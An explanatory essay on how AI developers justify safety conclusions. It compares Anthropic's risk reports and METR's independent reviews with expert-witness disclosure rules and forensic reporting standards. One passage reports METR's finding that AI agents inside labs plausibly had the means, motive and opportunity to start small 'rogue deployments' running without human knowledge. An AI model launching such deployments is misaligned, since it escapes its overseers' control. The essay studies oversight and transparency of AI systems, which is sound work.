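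One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to no. A reviewer who works from a developer's summary can repeat its errors.

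Two steps in the argument also lacked support, and better survey results would not have supplied it. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that dangerous automation would appear in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. Anthropic also inferred that the risk was low from the model's inability to fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically if it ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

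METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had sent it additional evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but still not enough. Its own evaluations persuaded it, together with months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field.

Much of that evidence did not exist in February. It is a good reason to believe, looking back, that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but it can't justify a decision Anthropic made before the evidence came in. A headline such as "independent reviewer agrees that risk is very low" would be true of the May review but would leave out its main finding, that the report did not support its own conclusion.

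### Four tests for a redaction

METR uses four tests to assess what a company has cut from the public version of a report.

| Test | Question | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove? | Fairly small passages on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
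| Justification | Do its stated reasons fit? | Yes: risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity | Mostly, but METR would have worded one label differently |
| Balance | Is the cut reasonable, given the public's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, though some of one passage could have been public |
| Materiality | Does the missing text matter to METR's assessment? | Yes, in the case of the compute estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 | Not much |

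A reviewer helps the public most by saying whether the hidden passages affected its judgment. If they didn't, the public can treat the visible argument as nearly complete, but otherwise it needs to know which step depends on them. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to summarise the missing material about differences between models, because it affected both the claim about the model's limited abilities and the extension of the report to Opus 4.1. The final version explained that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the growth in effective compute and some details about Opus 4.1. Readers could then tell which part of the argument used the numbers, though they still couldn't see them.

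It also helps to mark each redaction where it occurs, as Anthropic did. METR could then attest that Anthropic had marked them all, which assured readers that the rest of the text was intact.

But these tests apply only to passages that a company wrote into a report and then removed. The section on automated research relied heavily on private test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, yet it had no redactions for METR to comment on. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the underlying evidence. A report with no redactions can be less open than one with five, because its writers may have left out the sensitive evidence from the start.

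Companies can also redact the review. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement to see Anthropic's evidence, and the terms have changed between exercises.

| Publication | What the company controlled | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review, October 2025 | A check of the review before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
| Review, March 2026 | Redaction, and a veto over publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
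| Review, May 2026 | Redaction, and a veto over publication | No redactions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Release of the company's own private information, but no approval of the report | Companies removed some supporting detail |
| Assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Redaction of private information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The issue that METR reworded in March concerned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was probably as well aligned as Opus 4.5 because the two models were so similar. METR knew privately how training had changed and thought the changes might be too large for the argument to hold. In the published wording, METR described the changes in less detail.

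Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews, so any published review is by definition one it did not veto. METR could at least say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions, with no veto over publication.

### Four companies at once

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

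METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

The report opens with a statement from METR that, except where the text notes otherwise, no additional redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. This applies the materiality test to the whole report. Readers don't have to wonder whether every vague passage hides something decisive, and METR stakes its reputation on that claim.

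METR acknowledged the limits of that statement. It noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and these removals were not marked in the text. An outsider might have found some of those details important, since people disagree about which evidence matters.

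Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. If five companies had started and the one with the worst results had dropped out, the published report would look the same as if only four had ever taken part. The report can still be right about the four companies it covers, but readers can't treat them as a fair sample of the industry or infer anything from another company's absence.

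METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. This was part of why it offered the silent exit, and it objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a customer or regulator might have found those more useful than an industry-wide finding.

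METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing it disclosed gives a specific reason to doubt them. Its account of the process makes the report more credible, because few reviewers volunteer this much about their own compromises. Still, one reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does, which is a fair description of a voluntary system.

### When most of the important evidence is missing

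METR published two more documents about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's August report and the models it had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Anyone who reads only the judgement about risk would miss the disagreement about the warning.

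The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to AI. On benchmarks, the company seemed to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

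Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and METR did so at the top of its report. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

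Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might help other companies accelerate, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right tradeoff but said it was still weighing the pros and cons. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

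The second reason is serious, because publishing a technique that doubled the speed of AI research could do real harm. But safety and profit are reasons for exactly the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one led to any particular cut. METR had access to the full evidence and could have applied the test of balance it used in 2025.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. NDTV reported some disagreement within METR's team. This limits how much the public can rely on one reviewer's judgment. A single honest reviewer is enough to confirm clear evidence, but where experts could reasonably disagree, the public would learn more if a second reviewer with the same access reached a conclusion independently.

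### What the law requires

METR saw this evidence because companies agreed to show it. The law requires less outside scrutiny than these reviews provided, though it sets some minimum disclosure rules.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and to say how far they involved outside evaluators. They may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as the need for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

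These rules correspond to METR's tests of scope and justification but include no equivalent of its materiality test. A developer could therefore state that it had removed a trade secret without telling readers that its conclusion depended on the missing passage. The duty to keep the original is still valuable because, if something goes wrong three years later, investigators can compare what the developer published with what it knew.

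The European Union relies more on a regulator. Developers can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the chapter on safety and security give the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The report must also describe reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are close to a list of defeaters, which few system cards contain.

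The Code also requires random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations. Random selection prevents a developer from picking flattering examples. But these reports go to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary, so Europeans have to rely on officials to judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An incident report can expose a false conclusion, but it is less useful for checking the reasoning before an incident happens.

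### Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The tokens are worth money, but METR probably depends on the companies more for access, because it can't buy that elsewhere.

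METR's list of model evaluations shows how much METR depends on developers for access. Of the 15 reports it published between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 were partnerships with developers, including those on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The three without any company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can test such models without permission, but it would still need permission to see how a developer monitors its agents or what the developer's staff said in a survey.

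A reviewer can refuse a company's money and still depend on its goodwill. AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, tries to address both kinds of dependence by setting minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Common conditions would make it harder for a company to choose whichever evaluator asks for the least. METR is also trying to make access more regular. It has proposed that developers work with it to publish evidence about incidents inside the company, whether the company's own agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is accelerating research.

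Somebody other than the company's managers could also choose the reviewer. Anthropic already has a body that could do this, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and help to select its board. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. He thought it should request one next time. METR later reviewed one section of that report, but as part of an exercise that Anthropic had started. If the Trust requested a review, the reviewer could examine the same evidence, and the company's managers would have less control over which questions the reviewer asked.

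## What must an expert witness disclose to a court?

Jurors who hear an engineer explain why a brake failed, like readers of a system card, have to decide whether to accept a conclusion they couldn't have reached themselves. Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries, and their rules specify what the expert must disclose.

An ordinary witness mostly reports what they saw, heard or did. An expert may also draw conclusions from the facts, because some facts mean little to people without the right training. The committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023) suggest a common-sense test for when to allow this. If an untrained person could decide the issue sensibly without specialist help, the expert's opinion is a waste of time.

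The court expects expert witnesses to give reasons for their conclusions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the leading American case on scientific evidence, the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to an appeals court. The judges there wrote that they had been given only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances of reliability, and that "Under Daubert, that's not enough." A developer that publishes a safety conclusion without its reasons gives readers much the same information.

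### Six items in a written report

In a federal civil case, an expert hired to testify must normally write and sign a report, which the other side receives before trial. Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists six things the report must contain.

Item (i) is a complete statement of the expert's opinions and the basis and reasons for them, so an expert who gives only the opinions hasn't complied.

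Item (ii) is the facts or data that the expert considered, which is broader than what she relied on. If an expert reads nine studies and bases her opinion on six, she has to disclose all nine, including any she rejected because they contradicted her opinion. Lawyers argue over this item. For example, in a case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the plaintiffs complained that an expert had named none of the witnesses or documents behind her statement of facts.

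Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, the expert must also disclose (iii) any exhibits, such as charts, that will summarise or support their opinions; (iv) their qualifications, with a list of everything they published in the previous ten years; (v) a list of the cases in which they testified as an expert in the previous four years, at trial or in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial); and (vi) how much they are being paid. An opponent can look up the testimony in (v) to see whether the expert used to say something else.

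Rule 26 requires an expert's report so that the other side has a reasonable chance to prepare an effective cross-examination and perhaps find experts of its own, according to the 1993 committee notes quoted by Software Litigation Consulting. A party that fails to disclose what the rule requires can't use the missing information or witness, unless the failure was harmless or substantially justified. Faegre Drinker's *Failure to Fully Disclose Expert Opinions Results in Summary Judgment* (2021) describes a case in which this penalty decided the outcome before trial.

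Since 2010, however, this rule has protected from disclosure the expert's drafts and most of their communications with the lawyers who hired them, except those about pay and about facts or assumptions the lawyers supplied. An opponent may therefore never learn how weak the first version of the argument was. Private reviews of AI risk reports have the same problem.

### What the judge checks

Disclosure doesn't guarantee that a jury will hear the opinion. *Daubert* concerned a drug for morning sickness that two families blamed for their children's birth defects, and it made federal trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable expert evidence. The Court gave them five things to consider:

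- whether anyone can test the expert's theory or technique, or has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards that control its use
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

Judges don't have to use all five factors, and other questions may matter more, such as whether the expert developed the opinion through independent research or expressly for the lawsuit, and whether they dealt with the obvious alternative explanations. An AI developer would find it especially hard to give an error rate, since hardly anyone has checked how often a conclusion of "very low risk" turns out to be wrong.

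Evidence Rule 702 now sets the standard for admitting expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party doesn't have to show that the opinion is correct, so two experts who disagree completely can both be allowed to testify.

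The 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the text because many judges had been leaving juries to evaluate opinions with weak foundations. It also tightened the last requirement, so that an opinion must stay within what the expert's basis and method can support. According to the notes, jurors may lack the knowledge to notice when an expert claims more than that. The same reason applies to readers of system cards. Under the notes, forensic witnesses should avoid claims of absolute certainty and give error rates where possible.

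An expert may rely on experience instead of a scientific method, but must then explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the conclusion, and how it applies to the facts. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 drew on their experience, but a tally of their answers does not include any of these explanations.

### The gap in Joiner

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the experts' data were real but their conclusion didn't follow from them. Robert Joiner, an electrician, was exposed at work to transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with industrial chemicals called PCBs. He got lung cancer at 37. He had smoked and had a family history of lung cancer, but he argued that the PCBs had promoted the disease, and his experts were prepared to testify that they had.

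Joiner's experts relied partly on experiments in which researchers injected massive doses of concentrated PCBs into the stomachs or abdomens of infant mice, which then developed tumours. Joiner was an adult, his exposure was far smaller, and he had a different kind of cancer. No study showed that adult mice developed cancer after exposure to PCBs. One of his experts admitted that no study had shown PCBs to cause cancer in any other species.

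The experts also cited four studies of people.

| Group studied | Lung cancer deaths | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at an Italian capacitor plant | Higher than expected | The researchers saw no grounds for linking the deaths to exposure at the plant |
| Workers at a Monsanto plant in Illinois | Somewhat higher than expected | The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers didn't suggest a link |
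| Workers at a Norwegian cable company | Significantly higher | The workers' exposure was to mineral oil, and the study didn't mention PCBs |
| People in Japan exposed to PCBs | Significantly higher | They had also taken in other possible carcinogens, including toxic rice oil |

The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to do so. It said that no rule requires a judge to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so. A judge may decide that there is "simply too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

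In the terms used for safety cases, Joiner's experts had observations and a claim but no adequate warrant connecting them. The mouse studies had the same weakness as tests on practice networks that are nothing like real ones. Disclosure exposed this gap, which a judge could not have seen after hearing only that "animal and human studies link PCBs to cancer."

Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the decision. The trial judge had examined each study separately and found it inadequate, but the experts had based their opinion on all the studies together. Stevens saw nothing unscientific in weighing all the available evidence, and pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks that way. AI developers make a similar defence when they decline to name a single decisive test. The defence is fair up to a point, since several imperfect studies can jointly support a conclusion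 if their flaws are different. But somebody has to explain how the studies do that, not just say that they considered everything.

### The opinion first, the basis later

Evidence Rule 703 lets an expert rely on material that the jury isn't allowed to hear, provided that experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. A doctor can base a diagnosis on hospital records and what the nurses said, without every nurse having to testify. But a self-described "accidentologist" can't use bystanders' statements to work out where two cars collided, because they aren't a reasonable basis for an expert opinion. The party that called the expert may tell the jury about otherwise inadmissible material only if its value in judging the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice.

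Evidence Rule 705 lets an expert state an opinion, with reasons, before giving the underlying facts or data, unless the judge orders otherwise. The opponent can demand them in cross-examination. A witness may therefore begin with "the weld failed because of a manufacturing defect" and give the measurements only if asked.

Letting an expert witness state a conclusion before its basis works because somebody can ask for the basis. In a civil case, the opponent normally already has the Rule 26 report and knows which measurements to ask about. A system card that opens with "the risk is very low" also puts the conclusion first, but a reader who can't find the basis in the document has nobody to ask.

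Criminal courts are stricter when the person who made the observations doesn't testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert relied on an absent analyst's work to testify about a drug test. The Supreme Court held that telling the jury what that analyst had stated, even as the basis for the expert's opinion, violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), lower courts are split on whether an expert may still rely on an absent analyst's report without disclosing it, and most apparently don't allow it.

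### The English duties

In England and Wales, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules makes an expert's duty to help the court override any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. The accompanying practice direction says experts must not act as advocates and must consider all material facts, including any that might detract from their opinion. If they change their mind after writing the report, they must tell the parties without delay.

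In the report, the expert must give their qualifications, the literature they relied on, and the substance of the facts and instructions that matter to their opinion. They must also make clear which facts they know first-hand, who carried out any test, and that person's qualifications. Where there is a range of opinion, they must summarise it and give reasons for their own view. If they can't give an opinion without a caveat, they must state the caveat.

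English experts must disclose the range of opinion in their profession, but none of the six items in Rule 26 requires this of American experts. An American expert can satisfy the rule without mentioning that most of the profession disagrees, and leave the other side to bring it up.

Rule 19.4 of the Criminal Procedure Rules contains a similar list and adds whatever information the court needs to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. The neighbouring rules require the party calling the expert to disclose anything it knows of that could reasonably be thought to undermine the opinion's reliability. Under the criminal practice directions, judges should also consider whether an expert who draws an inference has properly explained how safe or unsafe it is, which is very close to asking for the warrant and its defeaters.

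A court can properly evaluate an expert's opinion only if the expert discloses the reasoning behind it and the premises it starts from. The UK Supreme Court endorsed this view in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish appeal that English courts have since followed. Earlier courts had held that a bare assertion carries little weight. Lords Reed and Hodge thought this was, if anything, an understatement, and called such evidence "worthless". The case concerned a home carer who slipped on an icy path on her way to visit a client and sued her employer. An engineer testified for her about health and safety practice and anti-slip attachments for shoes. The court allowed his evidence, and she won.

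### When a machine supplies the conclusion

Experts now use AI to prepare their reports, and opposing parties want to see how they used it. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the prompts used by its expert, Naomi Oreskes. The judge reasoned that Rule 26 allows investigation of an expert's method. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that the order was on hold in December while a district judge reviewed it.

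The same article describes a Texas state case over a deadly factory explosion. In the middle of his deposition, an engineer working for 3M produced about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M. Nobody can say how much the prompts contributed to that finding, but they showed that the engineer had asked for the conclusion before he had an argument for it. His signed report would hardly have revealed this.

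English rule-makers may soon require experts to disclose some of this without being asked. In November 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, proposed that experts declare any use of AI that generates or influences the substance of a report. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026), the declaration should describe the method in enough detail for others to scrutinise the evidence effectively.

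The problem is harder when no expert testifies. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). No American evidence rule directly forbids this. Rule 702 would apply to an expert who relied on the software, but not clearly to someone who only ran it.

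A proposed Evidence Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to machine output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The federal advisory committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, for instance, worried that it would include geolocation data and surveillance footage, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others objected to the cost of hiring technical experts, or thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union replied that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts.

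In May 2026 the committee decided not to move forward with the rule for the time being. Furman, the judge who chairs it, reported that members preferred a revised draft limited to artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, with room for other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft note suggests what a judge should look at:

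- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system
- whether the opponent has been told enough about how and why it works

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show, through validation studies or similar evidence, that the system is rarely wrong.

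Rule 707 was still a proposal in late 2026. The committee heard from panels of outside experts on 15 October, and they had trouble separating "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

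### Claude Sonnet 4 as an expert report

Anthropic concluded in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern." An expert might make this kind of statement in court. Suppose the system card were the expert's report and an opponent checked it against Rule 26.

| Item | What Anthropic published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Opinions, basis and reasons | A clear opinion, but mostly no account of what crossing a threshold would mean or which tests the opinion depended on | In part |
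| (ii) Facts or data considered | Scores on many tests, but not one sample question from a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons | In part |
| (iii) Exhibits | Charts and tables of results | Yes |
| (iv) Qualifications | None, because the opinion is the company's and no named expert stands behind it | No |
| (v) Earlier testimony | No list of earlier conclusions, though the older system cards are public | No |
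| (vi) Payment | No statement, though every reader knows that Anthropic sells the model | No |

Two of these failures matter less than they seem to. Readers can tell that Anthropic had an interest in the answer without knowing what its staff were paid, and they wouldn't have learned much about biological risk from a list of the staff's publications.

Item (v) is useful because it helps a lawyer find where an expert has changed position. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch noticed that Anthropic cited biology tests for Claude 4 that it had dismissed when it released an earlier model. A lawyer who found a similar change in an expert's testimony would start the cross-examination with it. The English rules would require the expert to consider the change without being asked, as a fact that might detract from the opinion.

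The serious failure is in item (i). Because Claude Opus 4 might itself be dangerous, a reader needs to know not just that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but how much less, at what, and why that put it below the thresholds. A judge who applied *Joiner* could reasonably call this omission an analytical gap. Anthropic may well have had good reasons that it didn't print, but an expert who leaves reasons out of the report risks losing the right to use them.

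### Who asks the questions?

Courts rely on the trial itself, as well as disclosure, to test expert testimony. The notes to Rule 702 call the exclusion of expert testimony the exception rather than the rule, and leave shaky but admissible evidence to cross-examination, contrary evidence and the judge's instructions to the jury. The opposing party has money, a deadline and a strong motive to find mistakes in the testimony.

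Under English law, a poorly reasoned expert report can prevail if the other side never questions the expert. In *Griffiths v TUI* (2023), a man who fell ill on a package holiday relied on an expert whose report gave few reasons for its conclusions. The travel company called no expert of its own and didn't cross-examine the man's expert, but criticised the report in its closing arguments. The UK Supreme Court held that this made the trial unfair because the expert had had no chance to answer the criticisms, and the holidaymaker won.

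Without a capable opponent, people may miss a flaw in the evidence they are shown. McAuliff, Kovera and Núñez tested this in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009). They gave 248 people eligible for jury service a simulated child sexual abuse case, in which a defence expert described his own study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility. Some participants read about a sound study. Others read about one with no control group, one with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the outcome. The researchers also varied whether the study had been published.

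Participants rated the expert's evidence lower only when the study behind it lacked a control group. They gave studies with a confound or a biased experimenter about as much credit as the sound study. None of the flaws changed how credible they found the child or how well they thought the police had conducted the interview.

These participants missed most of the flaws even though they had a description of the method, which is what more disclosure would give the public. However, they read a simulated case rather than sitting through a trial, and the readers of system cards include specialists who would spot a confound at once. A later experiment by Austin and Kovera (2015) found that cross-examination could teach jurors to recognise a missing control group. A system card gets that kind of questioning only if an outsider takes it on, as Stein-Perlman did with Sonnet 4, and Anthropic did not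 have to answer him.

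## How do forensic scientists state what a finding supports?

An expert can disclose every fact and reason that a court asks for and still claim more than the findings support, so forensic scientists have worked out rules for what an expert should claim. Suppose that police find blood on a broken window, and a laboratory reports that its DNA profile matches a suspect's. The scientist should report how probable the match would be if the suspect left the blood, and how probable it would be if somebody else did. The jury wants to know how likely it is that the suspect left the blood, but the scientist isn't supposed to answer that, because the answer also depends on evidence from outside the laboratory, such as an alibi.

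"The suspect left the blood" and "somebody else left the blood" are rival propositions, meaning statements that can't both be true. NIST's *Communicating forensic findings* quotes the British forensic scientist Ian Evett, who thought the most important lesson for the logic of his field was to consider the probability of the evidence given the proposition. People very easily reverse this and consider the probability of the proposition given the evidence.

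### From the match to the suspect

The likelihood ratio compares the two probabilities that the scientist reports:

likelihood ratio = P(findings | first proposition) ÷ P(findings | second proposition)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "if this is true". Suppose the blood had degraded, so the laboratory got only part of a DNA profile. The suspect would certainly match if he left the blood, and 1 in 1,000 other people would match by chance. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000.

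Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, shows how a jury could use this figure with a version of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the jury's odds before it hears the finding, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. Suppose 10,001 people could have left the blood, and the jury has no other reason to suspect this man more than anyone else. The prior odds are 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 1,000 gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 10,000, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1 in 11 (about 9%).

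Counting people gives the same answer. The person who left the blood matches, and so do about 10 of the other 10,000 people. The suspect is one of about 11 people who match.

A prosecutor might tell the jury that only 1 in 1,000 innocent people would match, so there is a 99.9% chance that the suspect left the blood. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, or transposing the conditional. The prosecutor has presented the probability of a match if the suspect is innocent as the probability that he is innocent if there is a match. Cuellar points out that this amounts to assuming prior odds of 1 to 1. The jury would need to have thought, before hearing about the DNA, that the suspect was as likely as not to have left the blood. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 would then give a probability of 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9%.

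Cuellar's best-known example is Sally Clark, an English mother accused of murdering her two babies. An expert witness took the chance of one sudden natural death, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring assumes that the deaths were independent, although something in the family's genes or home could have made a second death more likely. Even a correct figure wouldn't have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Mothers also extremely rarely murder two of their babies, so the jury needed to compare how likely the two explanations were.

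### Choosing what to compare

The *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), sets out a common way to report such findings. Scientists must evaluate their findings against at least one pair of propositions, usually taken from the prosecution's and the defence's accounts. If nobody can formulate an alternative proposition, the scientist must state that the report does not assess the value of the findings.

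The choice of alternative affects the ratio as much as the finding does. ENFSI warns that the alternative "he has nothing to do with it" may produce the largest ratio, because it rules out every innocent reason for a trace to be there. Both propositions can also be false, and the ratio gives no information about a third that the scientist didn't consider.

Propositions can be source-level, about where a trace came from, or activity-level, about what somebody did. ENFSI gives the example of a suspect who allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window with two distinguishable sheets of glass. Before examining his clothes, the scientist expects to find many fragments from both sheets if he did it. The laboratory finds two fragments, both indistinguishable from the glass of one sheet. A report on whether those fragments came from that sheet might look very bad for the suspect, but finding so little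 glass may count against the claim that he kicked the window. ENFSI calls it misleading to switch to the easier source-level question after seeing the result.

To make such a switch harder, ENFSI wants scientists to list the possible findings before the examination and to assign each a probability under both propositions. If the results are already known, a colleague who hasn't seen them may do this instead. The STREAM checklist has a similar item on whether an AI developer wrote down beforehand what would falsify its conclusion.

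When a suspect makes no comment, the scientist has no defence account to work with. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) lets experts supply a reasonable alternative, as long as they make clear that it isn't the suspect's account and offer to revisit the evaluation if he gives one. If they evaluate only the prosecution's proposition, they should avoid writing that the findings are "consistent with" it, because the findings may be just as consistent with the alternative.

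### What goes into the report

The third set of rules is an international standard, ISO 21043. Two parts of ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025) cover how to interpret observations and how to report them. The three sets of rules overlap a great deal but differ in how much information reaches the reader.

| | ENFSI | ISO | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and interpretation | The findings, and a labelled section that evaluates them | The results, including relevant observations and the opinions reached | No opinions in a factual report; in an expert's report, the results and the reasoning from them |
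| Propositions | At least one mutually exclusive pair | Alternative propositions based on the customer's question | Mutually exclusive pairs, with their level made clear |
| Assumptions | The background information used, with a warning that new information may change the conclusion | Other information the examiner relied on | Background information and the assumptions behind any statistical model |
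| Data behind the probabilities | Recorded in the case file | Documented methods, which validation studies should support | The sources of the data, and whether the expert relied on experience instead |
| Limits | Any limits caused by missing items or an unsuitable choice of tests | Known limitations, or a note that they are available | Limits on the opinion, and how far other experts might differ |

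The Regulator illustrates the first row with two similar sentences. "I found none of the material" is a fact about what the scientist did, while "None of the material was present" is an inference, because the method might have missed some. AI developers make the same inference when they move from "we saw no sabotage" to "the model does not sabotage".

ENFSI and ISO both let a laboratory keep some of the supporting material out of the report. Under ENFSI's rules, the data behind the probabilities must be in the case file, which the other side may be able to see. ISO recommends that the report state known limitations, but lets a laboratory leave them out if it tells readers they are available and supplies them on request. As with an expert's opinion in court, this works only if somebody can ask for what was left out.

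The Regulator goes furthest in asking experts to estimate how much other experts might disagree. The experts consider how good the published data are, whether others accept the method, and whether their own judgement has been tested against cases with known answers. They then rate the likely range of opinion as narrow, medium or broad. METR's researchers were very uncertain about much of the redacted evidence on Anthropic's research speed, so a rating like this would have helped readers who couldn't see that evidence.

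### How exact should the answer be?

The Regulator ties the precision of the ratio to the quality of the data. With a large, relevant and reliable data set, the expert reports a number to two significant figures, or to one if the ratio is below 10. If the data are limited but another expert can inspect them, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". An expert who has only experience to rely on expresses the ratio in words alone, and must acknowledge that other experts may reach a different conclusion. When an expert combines several kinds of data, the least precise kind determines how the expert reports the ratio.

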